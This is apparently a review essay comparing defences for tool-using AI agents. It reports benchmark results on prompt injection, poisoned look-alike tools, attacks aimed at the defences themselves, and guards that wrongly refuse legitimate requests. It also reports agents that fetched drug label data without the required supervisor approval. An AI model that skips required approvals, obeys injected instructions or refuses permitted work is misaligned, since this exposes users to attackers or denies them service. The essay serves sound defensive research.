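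The test leaves out the other 28 tasks, where a bad guard would refuse a legitimate request. Those tasks were worth checking because the guards had shown this problem before. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 small tests for the guards, and the fully automatic guards passed about 75% on average, with more wrong refusals than wrong approvals among the failures. Their best mapping model also missed about 23% of the policy passages that people had linked to a tool, and a passage without a link produces no guard.

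Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on τ²-bench with the same Gemma model as before. Without the compiled rules, 66.3% of the agent's calls that changed something in the airline tasks broke the policy (36.8% under a looser reading of the rule on customer confirmation). With the rules, 2.6% did. In the shop tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agent also succeeded more consistently over repeated attempts at the airline tasks.

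In the airline tasks, violations fell from 234 of 353 calls to 3 of 116, so the agent also made only a third as many changes. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, changes fell from 413 to 28. Success still went up, presumably because refusing the customer is the right outcome in many of these tasks. A company whose customers mostly ask for permitted things shouldn't expect the same improvement.

In NOMOS, a model proposed 79 candidate rules from the airline policy, and 10 passed the compiler's checks and its vote over repeated attempts. For the shop, 5 of 53 passed. The checks are automated, which keeps costs down, but anyone who has a model write tool rules should expect to discard most of them.

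FORGE's results on τ²-bench come from newer models and include all the tasks, 50 for the airline and 114 for the shop, with four attempts at each. Averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 63.0% to 77.5% on airline tasks, while Gemini slipped from 82.5% to 81.0%. On work governed by detailed rules, enforcement can help an agent finish, because a refusal with a reason sends it back to the right procedure. Most of the drawbacks in the AgentDojo tests came from rules that didn't distinguish legitimate work from attacks, whereas a rule that restates what the company already wants blocks less legitimate work.

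Checking the rules adds little delay. In FORGE, the median decision took less than a millisecond, and the average run on τ²-bench became less than 7% longer. The delay is larger when a rule requires an extra step. In another test by Palumbo and colleagues, agents researching drug side effects had to get a supervisor's approval before requesting official drug labels. Over 15 runs without enforcement, the agents got label data without approval 40 times. With enforcement, they never did. FORGE blocked 40 unapproved requests, and the agents then asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were still correct, and the mean time rose from 59 to 67 seconds.

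### Having a model judge each call

MetaPermit needs no rule about Bob, Eve or transaction histories, because its model labels how well each call fits the user's request. The hard part of the refund case is recognising that Eve has nothing to do with the request, and MetaPermit leaves this to the model, which can read the request.

Ma and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, an extension with 60 more open-ended tasks. They ran 7,545 attacks on each model, using five styles of injection. Attack success fell from 26.5% to zero with Qwen3-235B, and from 2.9% to 0.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. The six remaining successes for MiniMax were false alarms, in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's private reasoning and no harmful call ran. With Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, attack success fell from 9.0% to 1.5%.

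On AgentDojo's own tasks the price was small. With MiniMax, completion under attack fell from 72.0% to 69.4%. On the open-ended tasks it was steep:

| AgentDyn tasks, Qwen3-235B | Completion under attack, no defence | With MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 45.1% | 9.3% |
| Daily life | 61.0% | 14.8% |
| GitHub | 69.1% | 19.2% |

Unlike AgentDojo, AgentDyn includes some useful instructions among those an agent finds along the way, such as the to-do list in Alice's email. The model has to label an argument as misaligned if the user's request doesn't justify it, and arguments from a helpful web page often look no better justified than arguments from Eve. Two other defences that Ma and colleagues tried did even worse on these tasks. Nobody seems to have found a rule yet that reliably accepts helpful outside instructions and rejects the rest, and an agent that couldn't follow any instruction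 it reads would be of limited use in an office.

The method also adds a model request before every tool call, and Ma and colleagues don't report how much delay this causes. They did measure the effect of explaining refusals, which any of these systems could do. In 70 attacked runs in which the harness refused at least one call, the agent finished 60% of the tasks when it was told what was wrong, 53% when it was told only that the tool call had been denied, and 50% when it was told nothing. The sample is small, but the results fit the argument for giving a reason, and writing one takes almost no effort.

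### How far the results carry over

Many of these tests use GPT-4o, a 2024 model that follows injected instructions far more readily than some later models. Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 6.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 without a defence, which Progent reduced to 0.5%. As models improve, rules have fewer attacks left to stop, but rules that refuse legitimate calls keep refusing them. With MiniMax, MetaPermit lowered attack success by about 3 points and task completion by 9. A company using an up-to-date model will therefore see a smaller gain than the reported drop from 39.9% to 1.0%.

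Low average attack success rates also come mostly from tests that use fixed styles of attack. Some researchers have tried attacks aimed at their own defence. For example, Shi and colleagues injected text asking Progent's model to permit more tools, and attack success rose only slightly. But the defence's designers thought of these attacks themselves, and an outsider with enough time might think of others.

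### The missing test of unmapped tools

For a policy like the small company's, the biggest gap in these experiments is that the list of tools almost never changes. The person or model writing the rules sees every tool before the run starts. Progent refuses calls that no rule matches, and MetaPermit's last rule denies whatever the other eight don't cover, but neither team reran its experiments with the opposite default. No published study appears to compare allowing, asking and refusing when no rule covers a tool, though a few come close.

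ASB, the benchmark with ten scenarios, places attackers' tools among the legitimate ones. Progent let through 3.9% of attacks, and most of these used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed, so the model allowed them. Handwritten rules, by people who knew which tools to trust, reduced successful attacks to zero. When an attacker introduces a new tool, a list of permitted names is enough to stop the attack, provided that everything else is refused by default. Such a list fails in the refund case because the attacker wants a tool the task needs.

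*Think Twice Before You Act* includes a similar stress test, with a poisoned tool called send_money_latest next to the real send_money. Tool-Guard kept attack success in the low single digits. The paper doesn't test name-matching rules, but a rule for the exact name send_money wouldn't have matched the poisoned tool, while a prefix rule would have allowed it. Tool-Guard's reviewing model is normally instructed to accept a call when unsure. With that instruction reversed, attack success stayed near zero. This result covers only calls that the model has examined and is unsure about, not tools that nobody has examined. The test also used GPT-4o mini, and only about 10% of attacks on it succeeded without any defence, so there was little room for a difference to show.

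A company could also have software vet each new tool before the agent may use it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports a small test with eight malicious tools and some harmless ones. A language model that saw only the tools' descriptions rejected none of them, though it issued warnings about five of the malicious ones. With more evidence, including an analysis of the code, it rejected seven of the eight malicious tools and two harmless ones. A cruder set of rules rejected all eight malicious tools, but also five harmless ones. The test was tiny, but it suggests that a supplier's description of billing_export_all is a poor basis for admitting it.

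Yan tested how well a model categorizes 100 tools it hadn't seen before, many chosen because they were ambiguous or risky. The model's labels matched people's on the main type of action for 90% of the tools, and on the complete set of actions for 69%. It correctly identified whether a tool handles sensitive data 78% of the time. A policy based on these categories would therefore lead to wrong decisions about a fair number of new tools, and nobody would know that the category was a guess.

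Yan's study uses both defaults but doesn't compare them. When no rule covers a call, the software sends it to the user. In the experiment with people, five of the 18 actions fell outside every category and ran automatically. This did no harm because Yan had assigned the actions in advance, and none of those five went beyond the user's task. An unmapped tool from an outside supplier could go beyond it.

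A researcher could build a direct test of these defaults from AgentDojo without much difficulty. They could hide a few tools from whoever writes the rules, add them once the agent is running, and run the same tasks under each default. Some of the hidden tools would be useful for the tasks and others useful to the attacker. Testing the default of asking for approval would require real people, because a simulated approver who never makes mistakes would make asking look best every time.
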